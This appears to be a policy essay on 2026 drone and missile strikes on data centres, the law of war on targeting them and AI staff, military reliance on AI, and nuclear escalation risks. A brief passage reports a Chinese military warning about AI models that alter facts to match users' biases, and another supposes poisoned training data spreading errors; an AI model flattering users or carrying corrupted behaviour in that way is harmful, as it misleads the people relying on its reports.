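*Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) calls the attacks a new phase in Ukraine's air campaign against the Russian economy. The Russian government mostly spoke of them as a continuation of earlier attacks. The day after the first strike, Dmitry Perminov, a member of the upper house of parliament, told the news site Lenta.ru that Russia regularly answers attacks of this kind. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, did call the attack on Yandex unprecedented, but he was discussing how to protect the company's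 buildings. Vladimir Putin did not mention the drones in the public part of a cybersecurity meeting he held on 14 October.

Putin commented the next day, after the founder of an online marketplace had complained to him about Ukrainian attacks on its warehouses. "They started it. They shouldn't have started it," he said, adding that Ukraine should have thought about the consequences. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) presented this as a promise to retaliate for the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) said it was unclear whether he meant those strikes or Russia's own attacks on Ukrainian data centres. In either case, he was describing retaliation that was already under way, since Russia had hit a data centre in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv on 10 October.

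Moscow may have shown this restraint even if it thought the losses were serious. It could hardly declare its own data centres off limits after bombing Ukraine's for weeks. It was already bombing Ukrainian cities heavily, so it had few ways left to escalate without nuclear weapons. A government that calls an attack intolerable also has to explain why it failed to prevent it. The historian Phillips O'Brien argued in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that Russia was desperately trying to play down the strikes because it was worried about them.

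### Did Russia invoke its nuclear doctrine?

In their reported remarks about the data centres, Putin, Perminov and Shadayev did not mention nuclear weapons. Another official may have mentioned them, but Moscow's main public response did not include a nuclear threat.

The closest thing came six weeks later, on 23 November, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on nuclear weapons in a law journal. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports his claim that NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. According to the state broadcaster Vesti, he argued that massed non-nuclear air attacks that could cause man-made, ecological or social disasters raise the question of using nuclear weapons first.

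A lawyer could perhaps stretch "social disasters" to cover weeks without payments or communications. But press reports of the article do not mention data centres, and Medvedev wrote that Russia had so far seen no "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group whose assessment Vlasti.net summarised, thinks the Kremlin uses such threats to make Western governments restrain Ukraine's attacks on Russia in general. Medvedev has made nuclear threats several times since 2022 without Russia acting on them, so this one is weak evidence of how Russia views attacks on Yandex.

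The United States, Ukraine's most powerful partner, was more worried about fuel than about data centres. Donald Trump had been pressing Zelensky for weeks to stop attacking Russian energy sites, and blamed him for high diesel prices in the United States. The day before the Vladimir strike, he said Ukraine should get a new leader. *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, includes no complaint from him about data centres.

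### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of war divides all objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law. Civilian infrastructure must meet both conditions before armed forces may attack it, as Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, explains in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026).

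The first condition is fairly easy to meet. A data centre that processes military intelligence or runs an army's AI contributes to military action. According to Just Security, a contract between its owner and the army is not enough, because the building itself has to be serving the military or be about to. Amazon provides cloud services to the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that any armed force was using its Gulf sites. American rules generally require contractors to keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. If the Pentagon did use the Gulf sites, it is more likely to have used them to run AI close to the fighting, where delays matter, than to store secrets.

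The attacker also has to establish that a data centre is a military objective before attacking it. On the prevailing view, if there is doubt, it must treat the building as civilian. Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out whether it was a military objective, so its stated reason does not justify the attacks. The attacks were unlawful if no military was using the Amazon sites or was almost certain to use them. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) goes further and calls them likely war crimes. Just Security's more cautious conclusion is easier to defend because there is so little public information about what the servers were doing.

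Under Just Security's analysis, an attack on an AI company's data centre is not justified just because the site trained a model that the armed forces later began using. Destroying the site would not disable copies of the model running elsewhere. The case for an attack is much stronger if the data centre is running the model during the war or will be used to retrain it.

Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, two law professors at the US Army's academy at West Point, gives attackers more latitude than Just Security's reading does. They point out that "purpose" includes intended future use. They think a contract for military use can be sufficient evidence of that intention, and that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify as targets before any army has used them. They warn against presuming that every data centre is a target, but their reading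 could still make many of the leading American AI companies' large sites lawful targets, since several of those companies have contracts with the Pentagon.

Lawyers also disagree about whether backups affect the legality of an attack. Alcala and Nasu think that destroying a server may offer no definite military advantage if the same information exists elsewhere. UNIDIR says that backups should not affect the assessment. Just Security says that the advantage is still definite but smaller, so it justifies less harm to civilians. Copying data across several sites helps a company recover from an attack, and on Alcala and Nasu's view it could also give the company legal protection, though on UNIDIR's view it would not.

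### Servers shared with civilians

The rule of proportionality makes it unlawful to attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule is hard to apply to data centres because armies and civilians often share them. Lawfare explains that a cloud company may store military and civilian data on the same machines and use software to keep them apart.

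Suppose a data centre has 100 server halls and an army uses five of them. The United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a military objective, so the loss of the other 95 halls would not count against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks the attacker should count that loss. The attacker would also have to consider less destructive methods, such as hacking the five halls, if feasible.

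Both views require attackers to consider foreseeable injuries and deaths outside the building, but not inconvenience. Most of the known effects of the Yandex strikes, such as missing taxis and failed payments, would probably not count. But the outages also affected glucose monitors, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group led by a professor at Aalto and Oxford universities. Harm to a diabetic patient from a failed monitor would count if the attacker could have foreseen it. Foreseeing it would be difficult, since cloud companies seldom reveal which services run in which building.

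Ukraine publicly explained its bombing of Yandex as retaliation, but retaliation does not make a site a military objective. Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that the Yandex sites helped the Russian armed forces. Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centres supported Ukraine's army is relevant to whether they were military objectives, but it would have to be true of each site Russia attacked.

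Marko Milanovic and Schmitt examined both governments' reasons in Just Security's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026). According to ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, they found that Ukraine had not provided evidence of military use, so its strikes might be unlawful. ANNA News has an interest in reporting criticism of Ukraine, so its summary is not a reliable guide to what they concluded about Russia.

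The defending state must also take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians, for instance by keeping military work out of data centres that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea built a separate data centre for defence, and Amazon makes self-contained units that the Pentagon can move where it needs them. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime choices about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians in a war. A site that serves only the military is safer for everyone else, but it is also a much clearer target, which is awkward for AI companies.

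### May armed forces target AI companies' staff?

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos asked whether AI companies and scientists are lawful targets in wartime. A company as a whole is not a lawful target. Iran's list of 31 March named companies, but the law requires an attacker to judge each building separately, so Microsoft's work for the Pentagon would not make every Microsoft office a lawful target.

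Employees are civilians, and UNIDIR explains that they keep their protection unless they directly participate in hostilities. In 2009 guidance, the ICRC set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause serious enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend the act to help one side against the other. The guidance generally treats designing and making weapons as indirect participation, because somebody else has to use the weapon before it does harm.

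A scientist training a general-purpose model is therefore protected, even if an army later uses the model to plan attacks. An engineer who operates a targeting system for the army during a battle probably loses protection while doing so, even from an office thousands of kilometres away. Cases between these two are harder, and UNIDIR does not settle whether, for example, a technician is protected while keeping a shared data centre running as it processes targets. UNIDIR expects that companies may increasingly have to send engineers close to the front to maintain their systems.

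Four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, also became US Army reserve officers in June 2025. Serving soldiers are lawful targets, though reservists usually count as civilians when off duty.

People who are protected from direct attack can still be killed lawfully in a strike on the data centre where they work, if the data centre is a lawful target and the expected deaths would not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A frightened government may also ignore the law. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and an attacker who thought a few researchers were essential to a rival's superintelligence project might decide that killing them would be easier than destroying a data centre.

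### Why a peacetime strike could be different

Russia was already at war when it lost Yandex's data centres, so it did not have to decide whether the loss was worth going to war over. The UAE and Bahrain came closer to facing that choice, but they were under a much wider bombardment. None of the attacks hit a leading AI developer's main training site, and none took place in the United States or China. Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have very little effect on the global AI race, since Russia may be three to five years behind the leaders. No attacker in 2026 said it was trying to stop its enemy from reaching superintelligence.

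The attacks provide some evidence about whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja's view that AI hardware is fragile looks stronger after drones shut down two large data centres and damaged a third within four days, in a country that was expecting air attacks. But Amazon's customers mostly recovered by moving their work elsewhere, which supports RAND's advice to spread data centres out. A company could copy a finished model to another site in the same way, but it would find it harder to replace the chips it needed to train the next one.

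The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the giant AI campuses now under construction to become high-value targets in future wars. Bombing one in peacetime would be much harder to treat as routine. The law on military objectives applies only once an armed conflict has begun. Before that, the UN Charter forbids the attack itself, and the victim could claim a right to use force in self-defence. If the target were in the United States, NATO allies might also have to decide whether to help.

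Responding in kind would also not limit the violence between China and the United States as it could between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine could respond to attacks on its data centres by hitting Yandex without changing the basic nature of the war. If China destroyed a data centre in Texas and the United States destroyed one in China, each nuclear power would have bombed the other's homeland, which neither has ever done.

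The attack's apparent purpose would also matter. American leaders could see an attack on the country's most advanced AI project as an attempt to settle the balance of power permanently, and might expect attacks on other targets to follow. As in Schelling's example of California, failing to respond would make the country's other red lines less credible.

Still, a government that wanted to avoid war might have room to play the attack down. It has more choices about how to respond to a night-time fire in a privately owned building, with nobody killed and no certain culprit, than to a missile strike on a city. O'Brien predicts that states will attack data centres in conflicts short of war as they learn how important these sites are. None of the 2026 cases tests that prediction, but covert sabotage would be the easiest way for states to begin such attacks.

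An attack on an American AI site in a third country is even harder to judge. UNIDIR warns that a state may want to hit data centres in neutral countries if its enemy's armed forces depend on them, which could spread a war. A campus like Stargate UAE would belong partly to the American AI industry but stand on Emirati soil, so an attacker might doubt that the United States would fight for it. After seeing Russia absorb the loss of Yandex's sites, the attacker might expect a limited response, while the American government might see the attack as the first peacetime bombing of a leading AI project. The UAE would have to decide for itself whether it was at war.

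## When a military depends on AI, what does an attack on that AI threaten?

As far as anyone has shown, the data centres attacked in 2026 mostly served civilians. An attack on AI that an army is using to fight could threaten more. Generous and colleagues argued that such an attack would complicate red lines the victim already holds, and that how much would depend on how integral AI was to the victim's forces. They did not test this claim, but there is now enough public information about military AI to try.

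### How much armed forces rely on AI

American forces rely on AI most visibly for choosing targets. Their main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources for commanders. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If those systems are no longer available, officers who lose Maven may have no similar tool to use instead. Stanley claimed less for logistics, saying the Pentagon still had to connect its supply data for a war lasting months.

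A few companies supply much of the technology. Since 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a contract worth up to $9 billion to provide the Pentagon with cloud services at every classification level. Until early 2026 the Pentagon also relied on a single company's model, Anthropic's Claude, for its classified work. The two then fell out over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, who runs Pentagon research, has called relying on one model a mistake, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other companies' models, and all of Maven's had moved months before.

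Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, said it was still unclear in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Michael had reason to make the switch sound easy, but the reports of difficulty that Toh and Mullins cite date from March. Even by Michael's account, the switch took months, which would be too slow if a model failed during a battle.

Less is public about AI in nuclear forces. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its command systems makes AI central to data analysis and lists nuclear command and control as one of its five areas of work, according to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). General Anthony Cotton, who then led American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that AI would be used in nuclear command in a "tailored" way, to speed up human decisions.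 An essay from the Modern War Institute estimates that the American nuclear command system has more than 250 parts, and says it is unclear how closely AI-enabled conventional systems will connect to them.

China's programmes are secret, so the evidence is mostly about trials and plans. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a report by two US House committees found that the Chinese military uses the commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber exercises and has sought servers to run such models for a command system. The committees want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, which gives them a reason to stress its military uses, but they drew on procurement records. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of American models (AsiaOne's *Chinese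 military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

In July 2026 Xi called for wider military use of AI. A Chinese general, Zhu Xiaoqian, has since proposed that AI automate decisions in real time, as Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. But the military's own newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep that promise.

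Russia's best-documented military AI is in its drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one, the V2U, that can find and select targets using a small Nvidia computer on board. Destroying a data centre would not disable such a drone. Russia also reportedly keeps Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that passes on authority to launch nuclear weapons if an attack has cut off the leadership, but this does not show that Russian nuclear command depends on modern AI.

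### How a limited attack could cause a nuclear crisis

The nuclear danger comes from entanglement, in which nuclear and non-nuclear forces share systems or sites. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described this danger in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). His main example is the American satellites that detect missile launches, which would warn of a nuclear attack but also help to shoot down missiles with non-nuclear warheads.

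If those defences were stopping too many Chinese missiles in a non-nuclear war, China could blind the satellites to get its missiles through, with no intention of using nuclear weapons. Officials in Washington would see only that the satellites had gone dark, which they would also expect just before a nuclear attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". The United States might then issue nuclear threats or strike anti-satellite weapons deep inside China, and China would have to guess what the United States would do next.

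American leaders might feel pressure to act even if they did not expect a nuclear attack. The United States plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying some enemy weapons before they are launched and intercepting others, and it needs the same sensors and communications to do so. Leaders who were losing these systems might fear that they would soon be unable to limit the damage. Acton later added that he did not think the United States could disarm China or Russia this way, but he worried that leaders might be reluctant to give up a plan that would almost certainly fail.

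China and Russia would face a different pressure because both already fear that the United States could destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike. In *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton, Li and Zhao describe how an American attack on radars or communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces could look like the start of a first strike. Russia might respond by moving its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, which the United States could mistake for preparation to launch.

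No war between major nuclear powers has tested this reasoning, which rests on what the equipment does and on military doctrines that appear to call for attacking it. Officials and experts in China and Russia generally do not consider accidental escalation a serious risk. Acton and colleagues think this view makes such escalation more likely, since leaders who dismiss the danger take fewer precautions and may assume that an ambiguous attack was deliberate.

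### What AI adds

An AI model can run in many places and do many jobs, unlike a satellite, which has a known orbit and a fairly well-known job. A state may therefore not know how many of its military systems depend on the same model. Keeping copies of the model protects it against bombs, but every copy has the same flaws. If an attacker corrupted its training data, the same errors could appear in an intelligence report, a target list and a missile warning.

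Some of these connections go unnoticed until something breaks. In October 2025 a fault in one Amazon cloud region in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority. Many of the people affected did not know they depended on computers in Virginia. Armed forces presumably map their dependencies more carefully, but they may still miss some because they buy software from contractors who buy from other companies.

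AI also makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), Acton explains that malicious code can make a loss of data look like a malfunction, or feed operators false information, as Stuxnet did when it showed staff at the Iranian plant reassuring readings. In a crisis, operators might also make the opposite mistake and blame hackers for a failure caused by bad design, particularly if their superiors would otherwise blame them.

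AI models make plausible errors even when no one has attacked them. In June 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper warned of the "severe threat" from models that alter facts to match their users' biases, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026). An officer who received a false report that an attack was coming would have to consider whether it came from hackers, an ordinary model error, or the model's tendency to match its users' fears.

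Finding out who is behind an intrusion takes time. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked into its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

A shared model could do the most harm in missile warning. Before retaliating, the United States requires two different sources, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm an incoming missile. Chinese researchers are interested in using AI to merge readings from different sensors into a single assessment, according to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (2026). This could reduce errors from any one sensor, but it may also hide which sensor raised the alarm.

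Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both give one on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Now suppose that a single model processes both sets of data, and that a flaw makes it falsely report missiles in both on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The second sensor no longer provides an independent check on the first.

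### The nuclear thresholds

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Putin approved on 19 November 2024, lists conditions for possible nuclear use. One is enemy action affecting "critically important state or military infrastructure", if disabling it "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The clause does not specify a weapon, so it could cover a cyberattack. Russia carried it over from its 2020 doctrine, but in 2024 lowered the threshold for nuclear use in response to conventional attacks. Such attacks previously had to jeopardize the state's existence, and now need only create a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

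Both clauses permit a nuclear response without promising one, and the doctrine's principles include uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. Russia has acted more cautiously than the doctrine's wording suggests. In May 2024, when the infrastructure clause was already in force, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. In June 2025 Ukraine hit nuclear-capable bombers at several bases. Russia did not use nuclear weapons either time. *Is Russia's Nuclear Doctrine Worth the Paper It's Written On?* (Starchak, 2024) had argued that Russia's real red lines show only on the battlefield. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think that Kyiv was preparing a nuclear strike. Moscow might interpret an American attack on the same radar very differently.

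The American wording is more explicit about warning systems. Under the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The examples quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* include attacks on civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment ...".

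The Biden administration's 2022 review also left open the use of nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack. *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, in the same magazine, reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not expect to produce a new formal review and that the first Trump administration's declared policy was "very good". The 2018 wording is therefore the best guide to current American policy.

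Acton (2018) argued in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* that the U.S. threat to answer attacks on satellites with nuclear weapons was hard to believe. Disabling a satellite would probably kill nobody, while a nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions of people. China or Russia might therefore attack the satellites anyway, and the president would have to choose between backing down and risking that war. The same threat is even harder to believe as a response to a cyberattack, if it is uncertain who carried it out.

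China has pledged since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances, and it repeated the pledge in a white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, the pledge rules out a nuclear response to any attack on AI unless the attacker has already used nuclear weapons. Almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge, according to Acton and colleagues, but foreign officials and experts are more sceptical. In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system.

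China is developing the ability to launch a nuclear strike after it detects incoming missiles but before they explode. This could be consistent with its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first if the missiles were real and nuclear. If China launched because of a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

### One cyberattack, three possible results

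Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a limited non-nuclear war. The attacker uses malicious code to shut down one of the victim's cloud regions, a group of data centres that a company runs as a unit, for twelve hours. Only the victim's use of the region differs between the cases below. The example is hypothetical and does not imply that any country runs missile warning on a commercial cloud.

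If the cloud region handles payroll, an attack on it delays soldiers' pay. That interferes with the armed forces but gives the victim no reason to fear for its defence. The attacker might know from public contracts that the army was a customer, but probably not which of its services ran in that region. The attacker would also have to worry about the code spreading. Acton warns that such side effects are much harder to predict for cyber weapons than for bombs, because an attacker can't normally test the code on the real network.

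If the region runs conventional targeting, the victim's forces may hit far fewer targets until the region recovers. The victim would probably respond to this attack on its ability to fight by attacking the other side's command systems. The attacker would see the strikes slow down and could infer that its code had worked. It might not know that the same software would also help the victim find enemy nuclear missiles, and that the victim might therefore fear losing its chance to limit the damage from a nuclear war.

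If the region runs missile warning, the victim may be unable to tell whether missiles are on the way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so one could be launched and land well within the twelve hours. The attacker knows that it isn't about to launch, but it has no quick way to prove this. It may not even know that it has disabled missile warning, because it may believe that it shut down some other system, such as payroll.

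| What the region runs | American threshold | Russian threshold | Chinese threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Not met, unless the outage does strategic damage to infrastructure | Not met | Not met |
| Conventional targeting | Not named, but the list of examples is open-ended | Not met, unless nuclear retaliation relies on the same servers | Not met under the no-first-use pledge |
| Missile warning | Named explicitly | Met if the loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation | Not met under the pledge, though foreign governments doubt it most here |

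The attacker would have to spy inside the network beforehand to learn what a region is used for. If the victim found the spying code, it could need a long time to work out whether the code could also do damage. An attacker trying to avoid nuclear systems could therefore alarm the victim just by looking for them.

The example supports only a modified version of the claim by Generous and colleagues. Maven has more than 100,000 users and is central to American targeting, but losing it would mainly be a conventional setback. Attacking a small model that a few officers use to sort missile warnings could be much more dangerous. So how close an attack comes to a nuclear red line depends less on how much AI a military uses than on what the AI does and whether the victim can still see and respond without it.

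### Could separation, backups and human checks keep dependence low?

Armed forces can limit the danger by isolating nuclear systems from everything else. Some evidence suggests that they isolate AI in the same way. James Mazol of the Pentagon said in September 2026 that the department could not use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and according to the US House report, the Chinese military has explored using models on isolated internal networks. Three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, have argued that hackers probably can't reach their country's nuclear command because it is so isolated. But another prominent Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

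Completely separating nuclear and conventional command systems is difficult. Two systems cost much more than one, and every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon, so the systems have to connect somewhere. Some governments may not want separation. Acton and colleagues suggest that China may keep its forces entangled because the risk of hitting nuclear weapons could deter American attacks on the conventional ones. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* calls this "deterrence through entanglement" and points out that past strikes on dual-capable systems have not led to nuclear war. But entanglement deters only an attacker who knows that the systems are shared. A server that supports missile warning looks like any other server, so an attacker is less likely to recognise it than an aircraft that can carry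 nuclear bombs.

Backups have a mixed record. In 2018 Acton wrote that the planned American system had only six satellites for detecting nuclear attacks and four for communicating with nuclear forces. He recommended adding 20 or 30 small sensors to other satellites, so that losing a few would matter less. Each would be less capable than the planned satellites, and the government might be unable to afford both. The Pentagon's move away from Claude shows that it can replace an AI model, but not that it can do so within minutes. An older system is a useful backup only if staff still practise using it.

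The American rule that two sources must confirm a missile is the clearest evidence of a human check that doesn't rely on a single system. That check is much weaker if the same AI processes both sources before anyone sees them. Richter and Tom could not establish whether China has a similar rule, and found that Chinese technical writing emphasised speed and better algorithms more than political safeguards. They also cite a Chinese expert who used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation.

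The best reason to think dependence is still fairly low is that armed forces adopt technology slowly. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, made this argument in November 2026, and some American officials' experience supports it. One told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, partly because the Pentagon's unclassified AI service could not build agents or read email. But that example concerns office work, and the number of Maven users doubled within nine months once a war gave people a reason to adopt it. Low dependence in peacetime may therefore not last through the first weeks of a conflict.

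Low dependence also can't affect an adversary's plans unless the adversary can see it. In November 2026 experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor had, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Publishing which systems support nuclear forces could help an attacker avoid hitting them by accident, but it would also give a list of targets to an attacker who wanted to disable them.

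## Would AI that can find hidden nuclear weapons lower the threshold for nuclear use?

A state that thinks a rival's AI can find its nuclear forces may fear losing its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. There is no public evidence that any country can find all of Russia's or China's hidden missiles, with or without AI. But it takes much less evidence to frighten a government than to persuade its rival to attack, and some of the ways a frightened government might protect itself would make nuclear war more likely.

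### Why states hide their missiles

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe three ways a state can protect its nuclear weapons: put them in reinforced silos, hide them, or build so many that some will survive. Silos have become much less safe. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying one, but by 2017 better guidance had raised that to about 90 per cent, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of Lieber and Press's research.

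Hiding has therefore become more important. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and the United States relies on submarines as well as silos and bombers. Russia and China also have missile submarines, but they depend more on missiles carried by large trucks. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) attributes this to their history as land powers and to terrain such as Russia's northern forests. An article from the Russian International Affairs Council notes that Soviet submarines did become safer in the mid-1970s, when their missiles gained enough range to reach the United States from protected waters near home.

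### Detection, tracking and destruction

An attacker that spots a missile truck in a satellite picture still has to track it until a weapon arrives, and has to do the same for every other launcher at about the same time.

AI could help most with detection. Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than American analysts can examine. A model could learn to recognise China's launchers from the many photographs of them on parade in Beijing, then search satellite images for similar vehicles. It could check the results against radar, which works at night and through cloud, and against radio signals intercepted from the same place. Each source produces many false alarms, but a location that appears in all three is worth a closer look. Even a rough location is useful to an attacker willing to bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons.

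Tracking is harder because the truck can move in short bursts, at night or under cloud, and wait in tunnels. Destroying the truck depends on how long the weapon takes to arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck can be anywhere within about 7 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, and within 20 kilometres after half an hour. The second area is nine times as large, although roads limit where the truck can go.

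Geist and Lohn (2018) modeled this problem in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, an early RAND study of the subject. They found that destroying one launcher with high confidence would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones, if they arrived ten minutes after the last sighting, so 100 launchers would require 300 to 500 warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles per launcher would be enough if fired from close by, and even non-nuclear weapons might work at a range of a few minutes' flight. But the defender would probably notice such weapons gathering near its borders, and might conclude that it had to launch its missiles before they were destroyed.

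Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies mainly listen for them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that SOSUS, the US Navy's network of underwater microphones, can detect less than one watt of sound at several hundred kilometres, but only if the sound enters a deep layer of water that carries it long distances. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater.

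AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to a steel hull, and radar images of the faint wake a submarine may leave on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large fleets of radar satellites, together with laser satellites that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, and that underwater drones would have to follow it.

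Published research is still a long way from AI that can find hidden nuclear weapons. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 161,485 infrared images over three years, mostly at the Chinese port of Tianjin, for *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge*. A moving underwater vehicle pushes warmer water to the surface, leaving a trail of swirls. The researchers could not statistically distinguish individual swirls from those made by wind, and standard detection software failed. The trail as a whole did follow the vehicle's path, which future software could look for. But these were small uncrewed vehicles, so the results may not apply to a large submarine hiding deep in the open ocean.

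Another Chinese team, at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, connected a language model to an array of underwater microphones. The system estimates a target's direction and range and lists the evidence for each estimate, while older detectors report only whether a target is present. *From Signals to Evidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reliable detection, but the team trained the system on simulated sound, and no navy was trying to deceive it. *Domain Adaptive SAR Wake Detection* (2025) describes rapid progress in using AI to find ships' wakes in radar images, though a shortage of labelled images is holding it back. Navies keep their best methods secret, so these studies show only what public research can do.

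### How many missiles would survive?

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten launchers would survive, and the chance that none would is about 0.003 per cent (0.90 to the hundredth power). If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, one would survive on average, and the chance that none would is about 37 per cent. A seemingly small improvement in the attacker's ability to destroy each launcher can therefore greatly increase its chance of destroying them all.

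The outcomes would not be independent, because the same AI would be looking for all the launchers. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found a way to fool it, perhaps with a new kind of decoy. The probability of destroying each launcher is only 0.09 if the defender has found a way, and 0.99 if not. Each launcher's overall probability of being destroyed is still 0.90, and the average number of survivors is still ten. But the chance that none survives is now about 33 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance that about 91 survive. The attacker couldn't find out beforehand which to expect, since it can't rehearse the attack on the real launchers.

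Missile defence would then have to stop whatever the surviving launchers fired. The last column of the table assumes that each launcher carries one missile and that the defence has a 0.80 probability of stopping each missile.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, independent | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
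| 0.99, independent | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 0.99, or 0.09 if the defender fools the AI | 10 | 33% | 74% |

A defence that would be hopeless against 100 missiles could therefore be very valuable against the few left after a first strike. This is why Russia and China object to American missile defences that could not stop a full attack. But in the second row there is still an 18 per cent chance that at least one missile gets through. The table also leaves out submarines, and a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

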